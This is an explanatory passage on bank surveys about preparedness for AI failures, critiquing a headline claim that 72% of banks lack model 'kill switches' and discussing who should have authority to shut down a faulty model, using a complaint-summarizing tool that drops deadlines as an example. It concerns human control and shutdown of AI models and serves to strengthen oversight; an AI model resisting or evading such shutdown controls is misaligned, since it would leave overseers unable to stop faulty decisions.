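In June 2026, Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, reported on the Wolters Kluwer survey. The headline overstates the result. Wolters Kluwer asked the 230 respondents to choose the one area of responding to AI failures in which their bank was least prepared:

| Least prepared for | Share |
|---|---|
| Reporting an AI failure to regulators | 37.83% |
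| Shutting down a model | 34.35% |
| Compensating customers | 15.65% |
| Defending against attacks on the model | 12.17% |

The 72% is the sum of the first two rows. Respondents who chose shutdown may work at banks that have a procedure but have never practised it, while those who chose something else may work at banks with no procedure. The survey also covered AI in general, including older fraud models. Part of the confusion comes from Wolters Kluwer's press release (2026), which described the 34.35% of respondents as saying that shutdown procedures "aren't in place". The company sells compliance products, so it benefits if banks feel unprepared.

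Grant Thornton (2026) surveyed 950 executives and found that banks were more likely than any other industry it covered to call their AI controls untested. Grant Thornton is a consultancy that sells advice on AI, but the result still suggests that many banks have neglected testing.

Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a bank has to decide in advance who may order a local model shut down, because the model can repeat the same fault in thousands of decisions before anyone notices a pattern. If a tool that summarizes complaints starts leaving out deadlines on a Friday night, the engineer on duty may see the problem and can easily stop the program, but may not have the authority to do so if another department owns the system. The bank also needs a list of the summaries written since the fault began, so that employees can check the original complaints.
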